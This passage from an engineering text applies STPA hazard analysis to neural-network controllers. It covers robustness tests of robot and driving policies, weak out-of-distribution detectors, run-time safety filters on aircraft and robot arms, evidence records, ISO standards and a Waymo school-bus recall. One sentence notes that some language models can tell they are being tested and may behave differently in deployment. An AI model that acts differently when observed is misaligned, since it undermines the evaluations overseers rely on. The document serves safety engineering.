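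Most controllers don't face an opponent that has trained against them, so these win rates don't indicate how often a car would fail. They are still relevant to STPA because it assumes a worst-case environment. KataGo had played many games against itself, and its excellent average results hid a situation in which it reliably lost. If a controller has a similar weakness, one occurrence of the wrong situation is enough to make it fail.

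### Changing one factor at a time

To find out which unfamiliar conditions cause trouble, testers can change one factor and leave the rest alone. Fei and colleagues did this with ten robot policies in simulation. The table shows the success rates of three:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀ | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
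| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

The three policies perform almost equally well under familiar conditions, but they have different weaknesses. UniVLA performs best with a new starting pose and worst with a new camera position. A single "robustness score" would hide these differences. Changes in background and lighting are hazard-irrelevant for these tasks, so the same movements remain correct, but a new starting pose or object layout changes the true state x, so the robot has to move differently.

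The problem persists in 2026. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the policies AVA-VLA and CogACT succeeded in 95.0% and 94.0% of normal tests. With disturbances such as delayed actions, AVA-VLA dropped to 49.7% and CogACT to 58.3%, which reversed their order. These results are simulated, but *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation between simulated and real results for its own 28 tasks and 19 disturbances. None of these percentages is a hazard rate, because a robot can fail a task without endangering anyone, for example by freezing in front of an object.

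In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies in conditions that differed from their training data. They trained most of the policies on rural roads in dry summer daylight, then changed the scene, season, weather, time of day or other road users, up to three at a time. Changing from rural to city roads or from day to night lowered success by about 31% on average, while rain lowered it by about 7%. A small policy that learned directly from images succeeded in 63% of tests with one change, 56% with two and 49% with three.

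Other policies used image features from large networks already trained on a wide range of images. With features from one such network, BLIP-2, success stayed between 87% and 90% for one, two or three changes, so unfamiliar inputs need not cause failure. But this policy took about 2.4 seconds to process each image, and a car at 20 m/s travels 47 m in that time. A policy using features from DINO, a faster network, took about 40 milliseconds and averaged 84% success.

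The effect of changing one condition is a poor predictor of the effect of changing several at once. In the city, the BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 61% of tests on a dry day, but in 85% at night and 81% in rain. Averaged over policies, success fell by 81% when the season changed from spring to summer and the time from day to night. The simulator may account for some of these differences because it rebuilds scenes from recordings of real drives, and a city recording made by day may differ from one made at night in more than the light.

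### Removing a pedestrian or dimming the light

Editing a recorded image avoids that problem because everything else stays the same. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, gave six driving policies three versions of each scene: the original, one without the pedestrian, and one with the colors and brightness of night. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 90% of the darkened images, so the person had not simply disappeared in the dark. For each policy, they compared two distances:

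- F, the average distance between the planned path with the pedestrian and the one without
- I, the average distance between the planned path in the original light and the one in the dark

The pedestrian belongs to x, and the light belongs mostly to the hazard-irrelevant features e. A good controller should therefore have a large F when the pedestrian is in the way, and a small I. In all six policies, however, F was only 23% to 47% as large as I. Some reaction to darkness would be reasonable, since a careful driver slows down at night, but three of the policies planned to drive 12% to 37% faster and passed closer to the pedestrian.

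In 246 scenes from Singapore, replayed at several speeds, there were 787 cases in which a plan made without the pedestrian in view would have come within 1 m of them. When the pedestrian was visible, only 15 of the plans (1.9%) clearly moved away. This does not mean that the cars would hit 98% of pedestrians, because the policies planned from recorded images and never carried out their plans, so they had no chance to correct them a moment later. The darkened images are also not real night scenes. The comparison is better evidence that the light influences these plans too much and the pedestrian too little.

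### Tests in generated video

For robots, a video model can generate both the unfamiliar scene and what happens next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) edits an image of a robot's workspace to add a new background, a small or large toy as a distraction, or a new object to handle. The video model then predicts what the robot's cameras would record as the policy moves the robot's arms. The earlier *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) also edits images one factor at a time, but it predicts the loss of performance by measuring how unusual the edited images are, without simulating the robot's actions.

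The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. For the best policy, the predicted ranking of the four changes was correct or nearly correct, with new objects the hardest and distractions the easiest. The predicted success rates were too low, so they are useful only for comparisons. The videos also showed how the policy failed. For example, it reached for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

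The most useful results for a hazard analysis came from dangerous scenes. After the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot in the video touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the laptop with a pair of scissors lying on it. The team then set up both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. These counterexamples are strong evidence of UCAs because the team confirmed them outside the simulator.

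A video without an accident is much weaker evidence. The video model is also a learned network, so a strange scene may differ from its training data too. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another object. The videos lasted only eight seconds, and contact with small objects was often a problem.

Some language models can infer that they are probably being tested, so a controller built on one may behave differently in a test than in actual use.

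### A cause, not a context

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to a robot that carries goods around a warehouse. The robot moves at up to 2 m/s among people, and a neural network combines data from its laser scanner and camera. Negri, who leads a robotics safety center at Amazon Robotics, presented the proposal at MIT's STPA workshop in March 2026. It is still in development and no pilot has been scheduled, so its figures are assumptions and targets, not measurements from working robots.

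Its first UCA is that the motion controller does not provide the stop command. The context column reads "Human within braking distance; AI world state gap or OOD", where OOD means out of distribution. The first half is a proper context. The second half is a cause, because failing to stop for a person is just as hazardous when the camera image is completely familiar. UCA-9 has a similar problem:

| | Context in the talk | Rewritten UCA |
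|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | A person is within braking distance, and the AI's picture of the world has a gap or the input is out of distribution | The motion controller does not provide the stop command when a person is in the robot's path and within braking distance |
| UCA-9 | The input is out of distribution, and the output is confident but wrong | The perception system reports a clear path when a person is in the robot's path and within braking distance |

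Inverting the original UCA-1 gives a constraint that the robot must stop for a nearby person when its input is out of distribution. This leaves out familiar inputs. Negri's proposal covers those inputs in a separate constraint, that the robot must always keep more than its braking distance from any human, but a tester who works from the UCA table could miss them. The meaning of the original row would also change whenever engineers retrained the network, because retraining changes which inputs are familiar.

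A formula makes the rewritten context easier to test. The proposal allows the controller 100 milliseconds to issue the stop command in 95% of cases. If the robot can brake at 2 m/s², a figure assumed here for illustration, the stop command is necessary when

d ≤ 0.1v + v²/4,

where d is the distance to the person and v is the robot's speed. At 2 m/s, that is 1.2 m. It makes no difference to this distance what the person is wearing.

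Clothing matters in the fourth step of STPA, the search for causes. Negri's scenarios for this step are much more specific than "out of distribution". In one, workers wear yellow vests that do not match the training data. In another, the color temperature of the lighting changes from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, and the network's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without anyone noticing. The vest scenario could read: "Workers begin wearing yellow vests that were missing from the training images. The network does not recognize the workers as people, its output shows a clear path, and the motion controller does not stop."

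To test how a controller handles "out of distribution" inputs, a tester must first name something that has changed, such as clothing or lighting. The tester can then have the same person step into the robot's path at 1.2 m in ordinary clothes and in a yellow vest, under both the old lamps and the new ones.

An input's unfamiliarity is better listed among the causes of an unsafe control action than as part of its context in the table. Leveson and Thomas allow controller states in a context, and unfamiliarity could count as one, but the controller states in their examples help determine whether a command is hazardous. An unfamiliar input does so only if it comes with a physical change. For instance, a freshly polished floor may look strange to the camera and also lengthen the braking distance. The low grip then belongs in the context, while the strange appearance is listed as a cause.

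### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many engineers add a detector that raises an alarm when an input is out of distribution. Negri's proposal includes one, which would slow the robot to 0.5 m/s within two seconds. Such a detector sorts inputs by whether they are familiar, while a hazard analysis has to sort commands by whether they are safe:

| | Safe command | Unsafe command |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | The robot stops for a worker in ordinary clothes | The images are normal, but the robot does not stop, or its brakes respond too weakly to the command |
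| **Unfamiliar input** | The robot stops for a worker in a yellow vest | The robot does not stop for a worker in a yellow vest |

The detector is supposed to flag unfamiliar inputs, but the hazards are unsafe commands, whether or not the input is familiar. It therefore raises needless alarms when the controller issues a safe command on an unfamiliar input, and it misses unsafe commands on familiar inputs.

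A controller can issue unsafe commands even when its inputs are familiar. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests robots with faults that leave every camera image unchanged, such as motors that carry out each command up to 50% too strongly or too weakly. A detector that examines only the initial image cannot find such a fault. In the experiment with edited pedestrians, five of the six policies had trained on data similar to the Singapore scenes, and they still rarely moved away from the person.

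Detectors also often miss unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines two common types. One measures how far the network's internal features are from those in training, and the other how uncertain the network is about its answer. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different source. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs may be very confident that an airplane is a dog, because its training did not require features that distinguish animals from airplanes.

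Researchers trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A detector that used the network's features to identify the dogs as unfamiliar scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 larger image classifiers. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, these detectors also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Detection improved only slowly as the networks got larger.

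Suppose a warehouse robot meets a person within braking distance 10,000 times, and the input is unfamiliar in 500 of these cases. The robot fails to stop in 20% of the unfamiliar cases and 1% of the familiar ones, for a total of 100 + 95 = 195 failures. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag only those 500 cases. It would catch 100 failures, miss 95 and raise 400 needless alarms.

A detector as weak as those in the image tests would flag at most 200 unfamiliar cases and mistakenly flag 475 familiar ones. If failures are no easier to detect than other cases, it would catch about 45 of the 195 failures. The image tests involved classifiers, so a detector for a particular robot could be much better or worse.

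An unfamiliar input is still a useful warning. In this example, the robot fails 20 times as often on unfamiliar inputs, so engineers would have good reason to collect and study them. But they should judge the detector by how many unsafe commands it catches and how early it catches them, not only by how well it recognizes new images.

Making a network more sensitive to unfamiliar inputs can make it less accurate on them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain about images from outside its categories. It became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10%. It would be better for the warehouse robot to recognize a person in a yellow vest than to flag the vest as unfamiliar.

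### Which evidence survives a shift

When conditions change, an analyst first has to determine whether the physics has changed or only the controller's inputs. A polished floor or a heavier load changes the set of hazardous pairs, H, because the robot needs more distance to stop. New vests and lamps change only the inputs, so H stays the same.

| Earlier evidence | If only appearance changes | If the physics changes |
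|---|---|---|
| List of UCAs | Stands | Check each context and add any missing variables |
| Unsafe region | Stands | Recalculate |
| Counterexample | Still proves a UCA under the old conditions; replay it under the new ones | Replay it and check whether the command is still hazardous |
| Failure rate from tests | Lapses | Lapses |
| Surrogate, such as a decision tree | Lapses until someone measures its fidelity on the new inputs | Same, and its commands need checking against the new H |
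| Proof about the network | Stands for inputs inside the stated region | The theorem stands but may no longer rule out the UCA |

Failure rates and surrogates are reliable only for inputs like the ones engineers tested. The drone, for instance, had a perfect record in calm air but not in strong wind. A proof that covers every gap from 28 to 32 m still holds for a network that receives the gap as a number. But if the network receives images, and the proof covers only images from a generator that produces daylight scenes, the proof does not apply at night.

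Comparisons between controllers sometimes hold in new conditions even when exact figures do not. Yang and colleagues measured their policies in Boston, made seven predictions, and then tested them in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Four held, including the order of the policies by how far they planned to drive, but only 60% of the individual measurements stayed within the ranges from Boston. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the order of two policies reversed under disturbance. A team moving its robots to a new warehouse could use the old results to choose which controller to try first. The team would still need 299 new tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that this controller fails to stop in less than 1% of cases.

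## Overriding unsafe commands during operation

After tests and proofs, an analyst has a list of UCAs but only partial knowledge of when they will occur. Run-time assurance (RTA) can guard against them without that knowledge. When the network issues a command u, a separate mechanism estimates the current state x, checks whether the pair (x, u) belongs to the set of hazardous pairs, H, and replaces the command if it does.

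In the warehouse, an RTA mechanism could check many times a second whether anyone was within the robot's braking distance, and stop the robot if someone was and the network had not already stopped it. This would work the same way for a worker in a yellow vest, as long as the mechanism's own sensors detected the worker.

### Monitor, intervention and fallback

An RTA mechanism needs a monitor that checks for danger, a fallback that can keep the system safe, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes effect. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to the rule. Engineers can design the monitor from the hazard analysis. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) does this using UCAs and their contexts.

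The Simplex architecture, a well-known design, has two complete controllers. The high-performance one runs until the system approaches an unsafe region, and then a simple, verified one takes over. Engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety in Deep-Learning-Powered Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this kind of switching from filtering, which changes the network's command only as much as necessary. Suppose a car is getting too close to an obstacle and its network requests no braking. A switching mechanism might brake fully, while a filter would brake just hard enough. A latched mechanism, once triggered, would keep control until some condition was met, such as the car stopping.

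### The closest safe command

The filter that Hobbs and colleagues describe solves a small optimization problem at every step:

u_act = arg min ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BCᵢ(x, u) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M.

Here u_des is the command the network outputs, and u_act is the command the filter sends on. The expression ‖u_des − u‖² measures how far a candidate command u is from u_des, and "arg min" selects the candidate with the smallest value. Each of the M limits, such as a minimum distance from another aircraft, has its own barrier constraint, BCᵢ. If u_des satisfies all the constraints, the filter passes it through unchanged.

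A barrier constraint has three terms:

BCᵢ(x, u) = L_f hᵢ(x) + L_g hᵢ(x)u + α(hᵢ(x)).

- hᵢ(x) is the safety margin. It is zero or more in the states that the filter has to stay in.
- L_f hᵢ(x) is the rate at which the margin changes without any command.
- L_g hᵢ(x)u is what the command adds to that rate.
- α(hᵢ(x)) is an allowance, which is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it.

Together, they require that the margin shrink no faster than the allowance. At zero margin, it may not shrink at all.

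For the car on a dry road, the margin is the gap that would remain after the best possible stop, h = d − v²/16. The gap shrinks by v metres per second, while braking at u m/s² shortens the stopping distance by uv/8 metres per second. If the allowance is half the margin per second, the constraint is

−v + uv/8 + 0.5(d − v²/16) ≥ 0.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 m, and the network commands braking at 2 m/s². The margin is 35 − 25 = 10 m, so the constraint becomes −20 + 2.5u + 5 ≥ 0, or u ≥ 6. The filter sends 6, the permitted command closest to 2. It would leave a command of 7 unchanged. After half a second of braking at 6 m/s², the car is travelling at 17 m/s with 25.75 m left, and the minimum permitted braking is now 6.2 m/s².

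The allowance determines how early the filter acts. If the car coasts for half a second from 35 m, full braking would still just stop it in time. With an allowance of twice the margin per second, the filter would permit this coasting and then have to brake fully. A smaller allowance makes interventions gentler, but the filter also overrides more commands that were still recoverable.

The constraint combines speed, gap and braking, so it can exclude commands that fixed limits would allow. The command limiters on the XQ-58A, for example, let such commands through.

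### A neural network in formation flight

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to a planned flight test called Have Leash before anyone had built the system. A crewed lead aircraft flies a planned maneuver, and a neural network steers a second aircraft, the wingman, into formation with it. The wingman carries a safety pilot and is either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software.

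The control structure has four main parts: the ground station, the lead, the wingman and other aircraft. Inside the wingman, the network sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the filter. The filter sends its output to a control selector, which passes either that or the safety pilot's command to the aircraft. There are three layers of protection:

| Layer | What it monitors | How it intervenes |
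|---|---|---|
| Filter | Distance from the lead, boundary of the permitted airspace (the geofence) | Changes the network's command |
| Envelope monitor | Flight limits, such as speed and the wings' angle to the airflow | Switches control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | The overall situation, including line of sight to the lead and its jet wash | Takes control |

The appendix lists 69 UCAs and 86 requirements:

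| Source of the signal | UCAs | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Lead aircraft | 42 | 42 |
| Neural network | 4 | 5 |
| Filter | 5 | 16 |
| Control selector | 4 | 9 |
| Wingman's sensors and state estimates | 3 | 3 |
| Safety pilot | 5 | 5 |
| Envelope monitor | 6 | 6 |

The total is high partly because Hobbs and colleagues count unsafe feedback as a UCA. Many of the lead's 42 entries cover one item of data each, such as an incorrect airspeed or a missing fuel level. Under the *Handbook*'s method, most of these would be causes, which are identified in the fourth step. Comparing the network with the filter is more informative, because the filter has more than three times as many requirements, so much of the work has moved to a component that engineers can read.

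Three of the entries, slightly shortened, are:

- The network provides a command that would cause a loss of safe separation, loss of control, a geofence violation or harm to the pilot or aircraft, or that would exceed the envelope monitor's limits and end the test early.
- The filter provides a command late when the wingman needs it to keep a safe separation or stay inside the geofence.
- The safety pilot provides a command too early, when the network and filter are safe, and so ends the test prematurely.

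The entry for the network describes outcomes instead of a context, so a tester cannot tell from it which commands are unsafe in which states. The barrier constraints provide some of this information because they specify the permitted commands for every state, but they cover only separation and the geofence.

The filter could be late because its clock differs from the control selector's, or because a calculation takes too long. The filter and control selector therefore need a common clock, and the calculation must finish within part of the time available for each step.

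The analysis led Hobbs and colleagues to add a check that the wingman starts each test far enough from the lead and the geofence, because a filter cannot prevent a violation that has already become unavoidable. They also found that the crew needed more feedback from the network and the filter.

### The filter as a controller

The filter issues commands, so it needs its own rows in the UCA table. Hobbs and colleagues list unsafe, late and missing commands from the filter. They also require that it "shall only activate when necessary", but the appendix has no UCA for an unnecessary intervention. For the car's braking filter on a dry road, a full set might be:

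| Type | UCA |
|---|---|
| Not providing | The filter does not increase braking when the network requests none and the gap is less than 0.5v + v²/16 |
| Providing | The filter increases braking when the lane ahead is clear and a truck is close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The filter increases braking only after the gap has fallen below v²/16 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The filter returns to the network's weaker braking while the gap is still less than 0.5v + v²/16 |

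A wrong state estimate could cause any of these, so it belongs in the fourth step as a cause. If the sensors register a shadow as an obstacle, the filter brakes in front of the truck, and if they overestimate the gap, it brakes too late. Hobbs and colleagues trace unsafe filter commands to faulty position reports, a wrongly entered geofence and mismatched units, such as a speed in feet per second where the selector expects knots.

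The layers can also interfere with one another. If the filter turns the wingman sharply away from the lead, the turn may exceed the envelope monitor's limits. The monitor would then switch off the filter and hand the aircraft to the pilot before the wingman has finished avoiding the lead. Hobbs and colleagues require the filter to work within the monitor's limits but do not specify how much buffer it needs.

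In the method described in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), analysts repeat the third and fourth steps after adding safety controllers to a system, to check whether the new controllers are sufficient and whether they introduce new problems.

### A filter on a fighter jet

A related filter has since flown on the X-62 VISTA. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the network and tried to break the limits.

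Their filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h)).

The margin h comes from simulating what would happen if the backup began now, and β determines how quickly the filter's influence fades with distance from the limit. λ rises from close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has control. If the pilot requests 3 g, the backup requires 1 g and λ is 0.5, the filter commands 2 g.

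The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and geofence throughout. In one test, the pilot tried to roll toward the forbidden airspace for about 25 seconds, and the filter kept the aircraft flying parallel to the boundary.

The flights also revealed weaknesses in the filter. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter limited only the commanded value, and the aircraft's response was more complicated than in the model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The filter began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the filter's limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle to the airflow.

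A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good test of a filter, because the filter's guarantee is supposed to hold for any command. But the pilot's commands may have been smoother than a network's, which can change at every time step. Fourteen tests also provide little evidence about rare failures.

In April 2026, AI agents flying the same aircraft intercepted airborne targets 27 times in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). A parallel program tested improved protections meant to keep autonomous agents within limits set by an operator. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test Programs* (Bennet, 2026) describes these protections but does not report how often they intervened.

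### Interventions on learned robots

Results from robots show what happens to a network when a filter keeps correcting it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested two vision-language-action models, π₀.₅ and GR00T N1.5, on a real robot arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. A barrier filter changed the arm's movements when they would have led to a collision. The table shows task success in 20 runs per setting, whether or not the arm hit the obstacle:

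| Training and filter | π₀.₅, sponge | π₀.₅, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% | 0% |
| Ordinary demonstrations, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Demonstrations with varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| Demonstrations of avoiding obstacles, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

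The filter prevented every collision, but π₀.₅ then almost always failed at its task because the corrections had moved the arm into positions that were missing from the model's training data. A filter can therefore create unfamiliar inputs for the network it overrides, even when the surroundings have not changed. Training on more varied demonstrations largely solved this problem without increasing the amount of data.

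Training on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. Without the filter, π₀.₅ avoided a collision in 80% of runs on the sponge task after training with varied paths, and in 65% after training with obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%, respectively.

None of the 240 runs in the three filtered rows had a collision, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the average collision rate. For any single setting, with only 20 runs, the bound is 13.9%.

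A filter can also keep the robot out of unfamiliar states by slowing it down along its planned path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found that real robots succeeded in about 80% of tasks with or without such a filter. In simulation, robots using it had a 51% higher task success rate than robots using a barrier filter. However, Huang and colleagues point out that slowing down cannot get the robot around an obstacle that blocks its path.

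Engineers can also train the network with the filter switched on. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies trained this way learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) reports that performance drops when a policy trains without the filter's corrections.

Some networks need correcting often. *Aero-VPA* (2026) counts how often a safety mechanism intervened on a learned drone policy over 180 missions. In an average mission, the mechanism made the drone back off 0.87 times and nudged it 2.05 times, and its barrier rule was active for 12.9 seconds. On one mission, the policy succeeded in 6 or 7 of 36 attempts without the mechanism and in 19 or 20 with it.

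Here the interventions helped the drone complete its mission, whereas they hindered π₀.₅. But a drone that needs several corrections per mission depends on them in normal operation. If a UCA occurs in one of every thousand interventions, it will occur far sooner on this drone than on an aircraft whose filter acts once a year.

### Where enforcement fails

A filter enforces only the limits engineers give it. The filter for Have Leash has no information about jet wash, so it could steer the wingman away from a collision and into the turbulent air behind the lead. Hobbs and colleagues leave this hazard to the safety pilot. The robot arm's filter calculates the distance between the obstacle and the end of the arm, so its constraint does not cover a collision with the elbow.

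To prevent a hazard, the filter must also be able to measure what the hazard depends on. If the car's filter cannot measure grip and always assumes a dry road, it will command the same 6 m/s² of braking in the rain, when the tires can deliver only 4 m/s².

Perception errors carry over in the same way. If the car's sensors always overestimate the gap by 10 m, the filter may let the car try to stop up to 10 m beyond the front of the obstacle. Huang and colleagues locate obstacles with a neural network that detects objects in camera images, so their filter cannot avoid an obstacle the network misses.

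If the camera network in the warehouse does not recognize the worker in the yellow vest as a person, a second copy of the same network would probably miss the worker too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes how redundant copies of learned components can fail together, and recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor. A laser scanner, which measures distance, might still register the worker.

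Finally, some states have no safe fallback. *FAITH* presents a robot that can stay upright and outside a forbidden region when someone pushes it. If the push is too hard, the robot falls, and its controller can only protect its head and hands. In *Have Leash*, the filter has to alert the pilot if it cannot find a safe command. The alert helps only if the pilot still has time to act and a safe command exists outside the filter's options. A car between an obstacle and a truck may have no safe command at all.

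Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that these are ordinary engineering problems. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller's authority over the system depends on the assurance mechanism, and safety relies on a verified fallback. An analyst can examine the filter's equations, clock, sensors and units with ordinary STPA. The network may remain opaque because the safety claim no longer depends on its decisions.

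This is a strong argument for the filter in Have Leash, whose constraints are explicit and whose UCAs led to requirements that engineers can check. The argument is weaker when the filter is itself learned, as in *FAITH* and *Turning Safety into Competence*. Both use neural networks to judge which commands are safe, so an analyst again has to explain a network's decisions. On the robot arm, engineers can read the filter's equations but not the neural network that detects obstacles. The claim that the arm will not hit the obstacle still depends on that network, so engineers have to test it on the obstacles and lighting it will encounter.

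## Recording the evidence and judging whether the analysis is adequate

Whoever accepts or rejects an analysis, such as a chief engineer or a regulator, will seldom rerun its tests and proofs. They need to know what the evidence for each UCA covers, which they can't learn from a list that marks every entry "verified".

### A record for each unsafe control action

A record can be short, but it should give the unsafe region, the evidence that the controller stays out of it, the inputs for which that evidence holds, the controller version and what remains unknown. If the evidence is a search that found no failure, the record should also state how many simulations the search used and where it started. Analysts can use a surrogate to add suspected UCAs to the list, but not to rule any out.

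The records below are for a car on a dry road. A camera network estimates the gap to the nearest obstacle, and the two-unit network from the section on proofs converts this estimate into a braking level, u. The version numbers and test results are fictional. In record C, a truck follows the car at the same speed, starts braking one second after the car does, and slows at 5 m/s².

| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
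|---|---|---|---|
| UCA | The car brakes too weakly with an obstacle ahead | Same as A | The car brakes hard to a stop with a clear lane ahead and a truck close behind |
| Unsafe region at 20 m/s | d < 10 − u/8 + (20 − u/2)²/16 | Same as A | u > 5 and distance to truck < 60 − 200/u |
| Evidence | Proof that u is at least 6 m/s² | Enforced limit: a filter raises weak commands | 299 random simulated drives without a failure |
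| Inputs | Measured gaps of 28–32 m at 20 m/s | Every gap and speed from which the car can still stop | Motorway in daylight, truck 15–30 m behind |
| Version | Braking network 3 | Filter 2, with any network | Camera network 5, braking network 3 |
| Unknown | Other gaps and speeds, errors in the measured gap | Obstacles the sensors miss, brakes weaker than 8 m/s² | Night, low sun, failures in fewer than 1% of drives |

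Record A contains the strongest kind of evidence but covers the least. At a gap of 27 m, just outside the proved range, the network brakes at 5.5 m/s², although the car needs about 6.3 m/s². This is a UCA, and a reviewer who saw only the word "proved" would miss it. Record B covers this case, because the filter from the previous section would raise the command to 7.6 m/s².

The filter cannot prevent the UCA in record C because it can only add braking. The only evidence on C is therefore the 299 drives, which put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If a fleet makes 1,000 such drives a day, the tests are compatible with nearly ten cases a day of hard braking in front of a truck. A reviewer could accept A and B and still reject the car because of C.

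The version line shows what to redo after a change. If engineers retrain the braking network, A and C are no longer valid, but B remains valid. If they retrain the camera network, C is no longer valid. The proof in A still holds for the measured gap, but both A and B need new evidence that the measurement is right. In both cases, the engineers should replay every stored counterexample on the new version, draw new random tests and restart their searches.

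### Signs of a weak analysis

Some faults are visible without any knowledge of neural networks:

- A context names a belief or an error, such as "the AI misjudges the gap", instead of the true state of the car and the road.
- Each row of the context table has only one test.
- The analysis reports a surrogate's fidelity without the inputs used to measure it.
- The success rate ignores the listed hazards, as it did in the drone study when flights came too close to a tree.
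- The test logs come from an earlier version of the controller, and nobody explains why the results should still apply.

An empty "unknown" line is suspicious too, because for a learned controller it usually means nobody has thought about which inputs the evidence doesn't cover.

### What the standards ask about unknown conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), is the main standard for hazards that arise without any fault. It covers cars that behave dangerously because their specification or performance is inadequate, and it names machine learning as a case where this matters. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. ISO calls the circumstance that leads to the mistake a triggering condition. In STPA, this condition would be a cause of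 the unsafe braking, and the clear lane would be the context.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. A 2021 ISO draft labels the unknown hazardous ones "Area 3". Developers cannot list these scenarios, so the standard has them evaluate the remaining risk. They first set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, which may come from traffic statistics. They then set a validation target, such as a long drive without hazardous behavior, that, if reached, would show the car meets the criterion. To support a limit of one event per million kilometres with 95% confidence, a car would have to drive about three million kilometres without an event, in conditions that represent its later use.

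An average rate can hide a UCA that always occurs in one rare situation, so a reviewer should require both the rate and the list of UCAs.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI in production road vehicles. The contents of ISO's August 2024 draft match much of the record above, with sections on defining the input space, categories of evidence, re-evaluating the safety argument periodically during operation, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval. An annex contains a worked STPA example.

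The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 still applies, because ISO only began studying a working draft of the second edition in July 2026. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and work began in June on a companion report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, according to the German standards body DIN. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 applies to aircraft or warehouse robots.

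### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

In a real case involving the self-driving car company Waymo, listing the UCAs was the easy part. The UCA is that the driving system drives past a school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. It can be stated without a formula, and Texas law already forbids this action.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on October 17. In the document opening the investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, because the vehicles were covering about two million miles a week.

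In December, Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With that release, the software began to treat some vehicles waiting for a school bus as if they were blocking it, and those vehicles drove on.

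The recall report does not specify whether Waymo retrained a network, but this makes no difference to the evidence record. A change to one component altered what the vehicle did in a situation that the component's developers may not have considered. The component could still have passed tests of whether its new predictions were more accurate. Evidence about the UCA applies only to the whole software version that was tested, so earlier evidence no longer applied after the August release, even though the legal duty to stop had not changed.

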